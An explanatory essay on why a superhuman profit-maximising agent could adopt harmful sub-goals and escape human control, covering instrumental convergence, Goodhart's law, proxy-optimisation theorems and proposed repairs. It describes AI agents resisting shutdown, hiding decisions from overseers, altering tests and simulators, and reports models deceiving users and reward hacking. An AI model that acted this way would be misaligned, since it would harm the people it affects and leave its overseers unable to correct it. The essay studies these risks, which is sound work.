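# Why a superhuman optimiser could adopt harmful sub-goals, and why people may be unable to constrain it

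## The argument and the terms it uses

People who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have long debated whether a machine much more capable than its makers could do great harm while pursuing a goal that looks ordinary. The argument that it could has two parts. The first is that a highly capable system with an objective such as maximising a company's profit may adopt sub-goals that nobody asked for, including gathering resources and preventing people from interfering. The second is that rules, checks and off-switches become less dependable as the system's intelligence passes that of the people who apply them. Mathematicians raised versions of both worries in the 1950s and 1960s, and the argument took its present form between 2003 and 2012. Those who find it persuasive still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

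### A company run for profit

Suppose a company's board gives an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) control of purchasing, pricing, hiring and the company's computers. The board's only instruction is to maximise the company's cumulative profit over the next ten years. Cumulative profit is the sum of the ten annual profits, so a dollar earned in year nine counts as much as one earned in year one, and profit after year ten doesn't count. The instruction sets no profit target at which the agent can stop.

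That sum is the agent's *objective*, the quantity or outcome that people build, train or tell a system to bring about. An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on its objective. The word covers both a simple routine that tries ten thousand price lists and keeps the best one, and an agent that plans a decade of acquisitions. The directors presumably care about more than profit, so for them profit is a *proxy objective*, which stands in for what they want but captures only part of it.

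Since the agent cannot be sure how its actions will turn out, it needs a way to rank gambles. The usual measure is *expected utility*, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a new product will bring in $900 million over the decade if it succeeds and $100 million if it fails, with even chances of each. Expected profit is 0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 100, or $500 million. A chain of warehouses costing $40 million would raise the chance of success to 60 per cent. Expected profit would then be 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 100 − 40, or $540 million, so the agent would buy the warehouses. If they cost $100 million, expected profit would fall to $480 million, and the agent would not buy them.

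Profit in this example is a *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake. The warehouses are an *instrumental sub-goal*, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. No director mentioned warehouses, and the agent would drop them as soon as they stopped increasing profit. Much of the argument about dangerous AI depends on which other sub-goals an agent would adopt because they help with its final goal.

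A system's final goal can differ from its objective. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) surveys the research and identifies two main accounts of how a system becomes *misaligned*, meaning that it has goals or behaviour that the people responsible did not intend and would not endorse. In one, the designers specify the objective badly. In the other, called goal misgeneralisation, the system becomes competent but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. For example, a company agent trained while profit and order volume rose together might keep pursuing orders, very skilfully, after they stopped being profitable. Elsewhere, the company example assumes for simplicity that profit is both the objective and the final goal.

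The remaining term is *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom as well as science. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, expressly ruled out corporations. A firm can do things that no employee could do alone, but its parts are not integrated enough to form one intellect, and it is worse than a single person at many tasks. By Bostrom's definition, the world has not yet encountered a superhuman profit-maximiser, which matters here because people often reply that it already lives with them and has survived. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

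### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument fits into five premises and a conclusion.

1. People build capable systems that pursue objectives.
2. The objective leaves out things that people value.
3. Resources and freedom from interference help to achieve the objective.
4. The system will act on this.
5. People cannot reliably foresee, correct or stop a system that outthinks them.
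6. So serious and perhaps irreversible harm is likely.

In the company's case, the board installs the agent because it is good at making money. Cumulative profit doesn't count damage to the river behind the plant unless the company is fined for polluting it. More cash, more computing power and freedom from the board's interference would all raise expected profit. Because the agent is a good optimiser, it works this out and acts on it. The directors now understand the business less well than the agent does, and they notice late or cannot undo what it has done.

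Chalmers, who made a related argument about runaway growth in machine intelligence, points out that numbering the premises shows what an opponent has to deny and what denying it would commit them to. The premises here differ in kind. The premise that resources help with profit is a claim about means and ends, and would be true even if nobody ever built an AI. The premise that the system will act on this fact is a prediction about a particular machine, which might not see the opportunity, or whose training might have left it with a strong disposition against taking it. The premise about control compares the machine with its overseers (the people or institutions entitled to check, correct or stop it), so its truth depends on both.

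The premises must also be highly probable to support the word "likely" in the conclusion, because moderate doubts about each of the five add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a probability of about 0.59 that all five are true. At 0.8 each, the result is about 0.33. Neither figure estimates the danger from AI, since harm could come by other routes.

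### Where the argument came from

The steps of the argument appeared at different times. Alan Turing expressed the worry about control in 1951. In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do and asked where that would leave them. He thought that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel greatly humbled. The passage does not explain why a machine would resist being turned off.

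Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an example much closer to the company one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage comes from an objective that ignores whether anyone wants the bottles and from the owner finding out too late, without any cunning or resistance from the factory.

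Wiener focused on the delay. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An off-switch is little use to someone who lacks the information to know when to press it. Where people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His argument rested mostly on speed and did not require a machine cleverer than its owner. He expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. He also saw a further difficulty as machines improved, which he compared to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but the two are not fully compatible.

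In a 1965 article, the statistician I. J. Good made superior intelligence central to the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". When Chalmers quotes the passage, he leaves out this final condition.

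The best-known illustration comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper, which describes a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom wrote that a well-meaning team of programmers could cause this by making a big mistake in designing the goal system. The example is deliberately silly, but he considered such a superintelligence perfectly possible, as he did one whose highest goal is to serve humanity.

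Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, offered a general account of why systems with different goals should misbehave in similar ways. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have a number of "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be there unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a chess-playing robot. In the conference talk, which his organisation, Self-Aware Systems (2009), posted as *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, he predicted that the robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful, even though it had no interest in anything except chess. The reasoning is the same as for the warehouses but applies more widely: whatever raises the expected score becomes worth having.

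### Two theses about goals and intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this material into two theses that the later literature usually takes as its starting point. The *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can lie anywhere along one axis whatever its position on the other. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition doesn't require sensible aims, so an agent that plans superbly in order to count grains of sand is highly intelligent.

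Bostrom qualified the thesis. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether bizarre or humane. Some philosophers object that enough intelligence would bring moral insight with it. In that case, a sufficiently clever company agent might see for itself what the profit figure omits, though nobody can count on this if Bostrom is right.

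The *instrumental convergence thesis* concerns sub-goals, which Bostrom calls instrumental values. He calls such a value convergent when attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and when this holds for many different final goals in many different situations. He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's present final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. An agent that maximises profit and one that counts grains of sand have unrelated final goals, but each would usually do better with more computing power and worse if someone shut it down.

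The definition is more cautious than many summaries of it. It refers to many agents, goals and situations. Just before giving it, Bostrom makes a stronger claim about sub-goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue. The difference affects the whole argument, because a board wants to know about the one agent it has installed, and "many" may not include that agent. The thesis also does not make an agent's conduct easy to predict, because Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue the convergent values in ways that people would not think of.

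Neither thesis depends on malice. The company agent buys warehouses without any hostility towards the previous owner, and an agent that disabled its off-switch for the same kind of reason would not need to hate the directors. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might restrain. He observes that people reliably file their tax returns, yet nobody says they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would interfere with almost everything else they want.

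The argument does not depend on consciousness either. Chalmers proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, and argues that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Fourie draws on Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion. A bed has a function only because people made it for sleeping on, and an AI system likewise gets its ends from training and use. Certain means can become useful to those ends without the system having any inner purpose. Words such as "wants" and "prefers", applied to a machine, can therefore be shorthand for a pattern in how it selects actions.

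### From an incentive to a catastrophe

People use the same name for two conclusions of very different strength. The weak conclusion is that a capable agent with an open-ended objective will, in many situations, have an incentive to gather resources and avoid interference. This requires only the premises about objectives and about what helps to achieve them, not superintelligence. It is also compatible with good behaviour, because other considerations can outweigh the incentive. Grabbing resources may take too much effort, attract rivals, or conflict with something else the agent pursues. Bostrom grants that people might arrange matters so that an agent's best route to its goal is to promote human welfare, but he worries that the agent's conduct would change as soon as the situation did.

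The strong conclusion is that catastrophe is the default, meaning that we should expect it unless somebody prevents it. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends an extreme version, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI relies on claims that the weak conclusion does not need. It holds that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and the wrong ones. To support the first claim, it cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human. This is good evidence that AI progress need not stop at human ability. However, Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and the example does not show which goals a more general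 system would acquire.

Many informed opinions fall between the two conclusions. MIRI itself quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as calling a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 he said his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50 per cent. Fourie wrote in October 2025, before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, that the evidence for instrumental goals was limited.

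People who believe in the danger still propose different responses to it. Bostrom ends his 2003 paper, which contains the paperclip example, by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help remove other threats such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. MIRI wants governments to intervene, and maintains that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert the catastrophe.

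## Why maximising profit can damage what the objective leaves out

A board that tells an agent to maximise profit relies on the pursuit of profit also protecting the other things it wants, such as safe plants and customers who come back. In ordinary business it often does, since a company whose products injure people tends to lose sales. But the instruction gives the agent no reason to protect those things itself. The agent looks for whatever raises profit, and some of the most profitable actions may damage the other things the board wants.

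### When a measure becomes a target

Economists encountered this problem before AI researchers did. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* the general form people now use, which is that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it.

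Following earlier work by Pan and colleagues, Fourie lists three ways a reward can differ from what its designers want. It can give the right things the wrong weights, as when a company's accounts record injuries only as small compensation payments. It can measure a substitute, such as star ratings instead of customer satisfaction. Or it can measure the right thing too narrowly, as when it counts accidents at the company's own plants but not at its suppliers'.

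People usually defend a proxy on the grounds that it correlates with what they care about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if this held for past outcomes, the plan with the highest score is not necessarily the best plan. Not every proxy becomes harmful, however. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies what happens at the extremes, where the result depends on whether very large errors in the proxy are more common than very large amounts of what it is meant to measure. Suppose a board promotes the managers who report the highest profits. If reporting errors are always modest, the top reports come mostly from excellent managers, and being more selective still helps. If huge frauds are more common than huge successes, frauds fill the top of the list, and being more selective can stop helping or make the results worse.

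The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

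When an agent maximises only profit, the omitted variables at risk are those it can trade for profit, such as maintenance hours, staff rest and clean water. A variable does not move to an extreme just because the objective omits it. The profit objective also omits the colour of the factory doors, but the agent will leave that alone unless repainting them makes or saves money.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes how widely Russell's claim holds, arguing that extreme values are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty could restrain the company agent, which might keep its safety valves in case an explosion halted production. But it would be keeping them to protect production, so it would have no reason to keep any valves it learned production didn't need.

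### A hundred units of output and safety

A proxy can work well at first and fail later. For example, a factory has 100 units of resources to divide between output, x, and safety, s. The true value of a division is ln x + ln s, but the factory's objective counts only x. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so increasing either x or s from 1 unit to 2 adds as much value as increasing it from 50 to 100.

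| Output x | Safety s | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 7.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 7.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.99 | about 0 |

At the start the factory spends too much on safety, so moving resources into output raises both output and true value. A director who checked the results at 50/50 would find output up by two-thirds and true value up as well. By 70/30 the gain in true value has gone, although output is still rising. The final step in the table raises output by 1 per cent and lowers true value by more than all the earlier steps together. The early results were accurate, but they came from a range in which the factory had more safety than it needed.

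### When the damage is certain

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this pattern is unavoidable. Their model, which first appeared at a conference in 2020, has a person who cares about L attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

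Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot eventually pushes true value down to a given level, however low, or below it. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible to achieve or worse than that level. Mathematicians call the set of remaining states *compact*. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the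 result follows whichever attributes the person picked for the objective and whatever method the robot uses. Diminishing returns like those in the factory example help to produce the first condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so the service's true value is the sum of the four amounts. The squares of these amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so true value is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, the lowest they can go, which gives a true value of only 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a service that started out fairly balanced, true value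 rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the objective counted.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the theorem is too weak, because the damage depends on how far the missing attribute can fall. If safety in the factory could not drop below 40 units, the optimiser would stop at 60/40, where true value is 7.78, higher than at the start. He also finds the theorem too strong, because its first condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible score. Proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

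Neth's simpler condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every achievable world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Given the first theorem, this implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition is hard to deny for safety at a chemical plant. But it concerns only the end of the process, and neither paper gives a general rule for how soon the decline begins. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the original paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its meta-review noted a concern about how far the results applied to real settings.

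*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about human preferences a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. It considers objectives that, like profit, score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieved them. The paper's minimum is the product of two factors. The first reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The second is 1 divided by the best chance that any particular outcome is achievable, because the designer needs to supply alternatives in case the first choice is impossible.

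That minimum depends heavily on the numbers used. If the first factor were 2.3 bits and no outcome had better than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the minimum would be 2.3 million bits, less than a typical digital photograph. Marklund and colleagues reach impractical amounts because they think specifying one realistic outcome might take terabytes and the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value and argue that the difficulty would probably remain, but they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

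### Why a fine can work like a price

Profit-seeking firms already show some of this behaviour. Suppose a factory would have to spend $5 million a year to treat its waste. If it dumps the waste in a river instead, it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $4 million. The expected fine is $2 million, so dumping raises expected profit by $3 million. A firm that cares only about profit would therefore dump the waste and treat the fine as a business cost.

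Raising the fine to $12 million brings the expected fine to $6 million, so treatment, at $5 million, becomes cheaper than dumping. But the larger fine also increases how much the firm can save by hiding the pipe. If hiding it costs $1 million and halves the chance of being caught, the expected fine falls to $3 million. Dumping then costs $4 million in total, which is less than treatment.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw a related comparison with incomplete contracts, which economists have studied for decades. A contract cannot cover every situation, because the people drafting it make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and writing everything down costs too much. The objectives that designers give AI systems have gaps for similar reasons. The comparison shows that a badly chosen objective can do harm without superintelligence.

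Societies have survived profit-seeking firms, but that is weak evidence that they would survive a superhuman profit-maximiser. A firm acts through people who have other aims. An engineer can refuse to approve a valve, an accountant can go to the newspapers, and a director may care more about avoiding prison than about profit. The firm also depends on workers, lenders and customers, who can leave. An agent that controlled purchasing, hiring and the computers might depend on fewer people who could refuse. But comparing AI to a firm can also overstate the danger. Investors and competitors keep pressing a firm to put profit first, whereas designers might manage to train an agent to care about more than its score. Researchers have begun to probe this possibility by giving AI agents simulated businesses to run.

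### The obvious repairs

Designers can add a rule for whatever the objective left out. A rule that keeps the factory's safety at 40 units or more works, as the figure of 7.78 shows, because someone knew that safety mattered, could measure it, and chose a sensible minimum. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that looks after an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts parts of the grid down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. The looser settings would fail the tests, so it also alters the simulator. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

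Another repair is to cap the objective, so that the company agent gains nothing from cumulative profit above, for example, $500 million. The agent would then have no incentive for endless growth, but it would still gain from making the target more certain. If it had a 99 per cent chance of reaching the target, it would prefer a plan that offered 99.9 per cent, even if that plan required control of every supplier. The online essay *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes this point about goals in general. An AI able to take over the world would have to take seriously that a rival might do so first, so even a modest goal could lead it to adopt an ambitious sub-goal.

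A *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that is good enough, avoids that pressure because it doesn't need the most reliable plan. In the factory, a target of 60 units of output gives a better result than the starting point, but a target of 95 reduces true value to 6.16. Someone who knows only the output figures cannot tell which target is safe. A satisficer also has no reason to reject an extreme plan that meets its target. Its choice depends on which acceptable plan it happens to consider first.

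Designers could instead limit side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot keeps every missing attribute exactly where it started, optimising a suitable objective can only improve matters. In the factory, that rule would hold safety at 70 and output at 30, so the factory would never reach the better outcome of 50/50. A penalty is more flexible but has to be set carefully. If the objective subtracts a fixed amount for every unit taken from safety, and that amount is less than one unit of output, the optimiser still reduces safety to zero. If the amount is more than one unit of output, the optimiser changes nothing. A penalty that grew steeper with each unit could stop the process at 50/50, but only if someone already knew how steep to make it. The penalty also has to cover attributes that nobody listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

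Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the objective repeatedly. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or turns it off. In the factory, the objective should reward output until the split reaches 50/50, where an extra unit of safety becomes worth as much as an extra unit of output, and should then change. They prove that a version of this brings steady improvement under three main conditions: the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with people's ability to change its objective. With the side-effect rule added, the process reaches the best possible state.

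Neth replies that this requires people to measure the same things that were so hard to measure that they used a proxy instead. He prefers to let the system run until people notice that things are getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge, but the harm may be delayed or have another cause, and the approach works only if the system allows people to switch it off.

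Another option is to limit the agent's ability. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law: under a mild condition, even an objective that carries very little information can do some good if the optimisation is weak enough. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. The theorem shows that a safe amount of optimisation exists but not how to find it, and limiting capability also limits the benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes a more fundamental design change, which is to make machines uncertain about what people want.

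### Would it understand what people meant?

All these examples assume that a system takes its objective literally. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

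In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that a crude system might behave like this. His example is an agent that put a bucket over its head when its task was to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see. That agent had no idea what its designers wanted, but a superintelligence would surely know what people mean by curing cancer, and Thorstad sees no reason to assume that designers would have to give it goals as bare formulas. He tried Russell's request on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best available, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm.

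Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed this idea in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act, and it stores its goals in ordinary sentences that people can read. Its designers can ask for "a profitable company that treats people decently" without turning decency into a number. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that such agents help with badly specified rewards and with goals that go wrong in new situations.

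This serious objection makes the older stories much less convincing. It also weakens the result of Marklund and colleagues, whose main theorem assumes that nobody can infer the value of one outcome from another. Language models learn from an enormous record of what people praise and condemn, and they can often apply what they learn to cases that nobody has written about.

Thorstad argues that the degree of misalignment matters. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it threatens nobody. To be dangerous on the scale Russell imagined, an agent would have to care far too little about the harm, or so much about something else that enough of it could outweigh the harm. Suppose an agent assigns one point to every extra million dollars of profit and minus one million points to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. It would accept humanity's disempowerment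 for any profit above a trillion dollars. If its interest in money levelled off, as most people's does, it might not accept this for any amount of profit.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon go further and doubt that a superintelligence could keep a foolish goal. They argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system would need general intelligence to outthink humanity, and that includes the ability to question its own aims, such as whether paperclips are worth making. A system that kept making paperclips regardless would have to be intelligent only in the narrower sense of being good at finding means to its goals, and it might never become powerful enough to threaten everyone. If Müller and Cannon are right, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fails for the systems he worried about.

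The standard reply to these objections is that an agent can understand a value without being moved by it. A successful con artist understands what his victims want and fear. Similarly, a company agent could predict exactly which decisions would appal the directors and use that prediction to decide what to hide. If it reflected on whether profit was worth pursuing, it might judge by the standards it already had, which could lead it to keep pursuing profit. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. Those who think this is impossible have some reason to expect better understanding to produce better goals. For a machine, though, the outcome may depend less on who is right in that debate than on whether training connected its moral judgements to its choices.

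Thorstad's test provides little evidence on that connection. GPT-4o recognised a monstrous plan and gave the right answer, but it did so in conversation, where it had nothing to gain from the plan. Research on models under pressure to score well is less reassuring. Neth cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which language models flattered and deceived users because users liked it, or exploited flaws in coding and problem-solving tasks and hid it. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that modified the tests meant to check their code. Such models could presumably explain why a programmer shouldn't rewrite the tests. However, none of these cases is nearly as extreme as Russell's tumours, and Thorstad says the same of every known example of a goal that went wrong in a new situation.

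In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), Salib and Goldstein agreed that language models lack the arbitrary goals of the classic examples, but argued that they bring risks of their own. One source of risk is that training still relies on a proxy. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and reward the first model for answers the second rates highly. People can approve of an answer because it is honest and useful, or because it flatters them and they haven't noticed the mistake. So the directors may install an agent that knows how much they care about the river but was rewarded in training for reports they liked to read.

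## Why acquiring resources helps with almost any goal

An agent needs resources to pursue whatever goal it learns in training. An agent that cares about profit and one that cares about its directors' approval would write different reports, but both would benefit from more money and computing power. Omohundro and Bostrom think such resources help with nearly every goal, for slightly different reasons depending on the resource.

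### Money, energy, knowledge and better thinking

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) returns to his chess-playing robot. More computers to run its algorithms, or more money for chess books and tutors, would raise its expected number of wins. Its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it might do either to get these resources. The robot also benefits from acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

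Bostrom observes that the value of a resource depends on what the available technology can turn it into. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use outside resources to plan better for that region and to protect it. If a space probe could copy itself, an agent that built just one could eventually reach a large part of the universe, so even a small benefit might justify building it. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or have equally powerful rivals.

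Knowledge helps an agent choose better. Suppose the company agent can open a mine that has an even chance of making $100 million or losing $60 million. Expected profit is $20 million, so it opens the mine. With a perfect survey in advance, the agent would open the mine only if it was going to make money, and expected profit would be $50 million. The survey is worth up to $30 million, whatever the agent plans to do with the money. Information that could not change any decision would be worth nothing to it.

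An optimiser could gain even more by improving its own thinking. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro points out that an agent spends resources on a better algorithm once and benefits from it in every later decision. A mistake that altered its goals would last just as long, so he expects such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. He also expects them to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, and others could charge it for each trip.

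Bostrom doubts that agents would always try to improve their own reasoning. An agent that never expects to meet anyone who could exploit an inconsistency has little reason to remove it, and one with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

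### A hundred dollars and three goals

Three agents each have $100 and access to an investment that returns 20 per cent a year. One wants to plant trees, another to compute digits of pi, and the third to print copies of a poem. A tree, a digit or a copy always costs $1, and each agent cares only about its total after ten years.

Suppose three agents each want as much as possible of a different thing after ten years, and one of them wants trees. Each starts with $100, can earn 20% a year and can buy a unit of what it wants for $1. An agent that spends everything immediately gets 100 units. If it spends each year's $20 return and then its original capital, it gets 300. If it reinvests everything until the end, it gets 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619. All three agents will therefore reinvest for ten years, and someone who saw only their bank accounts during that time could not tell which of them wanted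 trees.

Suppose the first agent wants 200 trees and places no value on extra ones. It has about $173 after three years and $207 after four. It then buys its trees and has no further reason to make money.

The size of the target also matters. If the agent wanted 10,000 trees, it would have to reinvest for 26 years, and for most of that time it would behave like an agent whose goal had no limit. A short horizon discourages investment. If the investment carried a joining fee of $30, the remaining $70 would take two years to grow back past $100, so an agent that cared only about the coming year would spend its money at once. An impatient agent would also spend at once if it valued a tree next year at less than 83 per cent of a tree today, because growth of 20 per cent would not make up for the wait.

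An agent therefore has a strong reason to acquire resources when its goal has no upper limit or is very hard to satisfy, and reaches far enough ahead for investments to pay off. The company agent's goal has no upper limit, but it has a deadline, so in year nine the agent would not build a factory that paid for itself in year twelve.

As with the capped profit target, an agent with a limited goal can keep using resources to make sure it has met that goal. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might recount them repeatedly. Suppose its count has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and each recount cuts that chance by 90 per cent. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains soon become tiny, but an agent with no other use for its resources has no reason to stop. If the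 resources needed for each recount were worth as much to it elsewhere as a gain of 0.05 percentage points, it would stop after two.

Some goals give an AI no reason to acquire resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The example of the three agents also assumes that the 20 per cent return never falls, however much they invest, and that nobody tries to stop them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formally examines the wider claim about power and finds at least some truth in it.

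### When an agent leaves a region alone

An agent that wants more resources could get them without taking them from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to find out when such an agent would leave people alone.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region's final state, adds the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score.

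Suppose people live in region h, and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a plan that returns the resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually collect more energy than was used to make them. If the agent can carry out a cheap lunch in h without disrupting its best plan for everywhere else, it loses nothing by doing so. If the extra resources would also let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from h.

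An agent that cares slightly about h will still take resources from it if they would add more to its score elsewhere than it could lose in h. Suppose the agent's scores for the best and worst states of h differ by 10 points. If resources from h would add 15 points elsewhere, every optimal plan takes some. If they would add only 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave h alone. It may also leave h alone if extraction uses more resources than it yields, or if it has no use for more, like the agent that already has its 200 trees.

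Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful AI would not ignore humanity merely because space contains so much more energy than Earth, since the AI could take both. Anyone claiming that it would leave Earth alone would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields. They consider this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly 3 kilowatt-hours.

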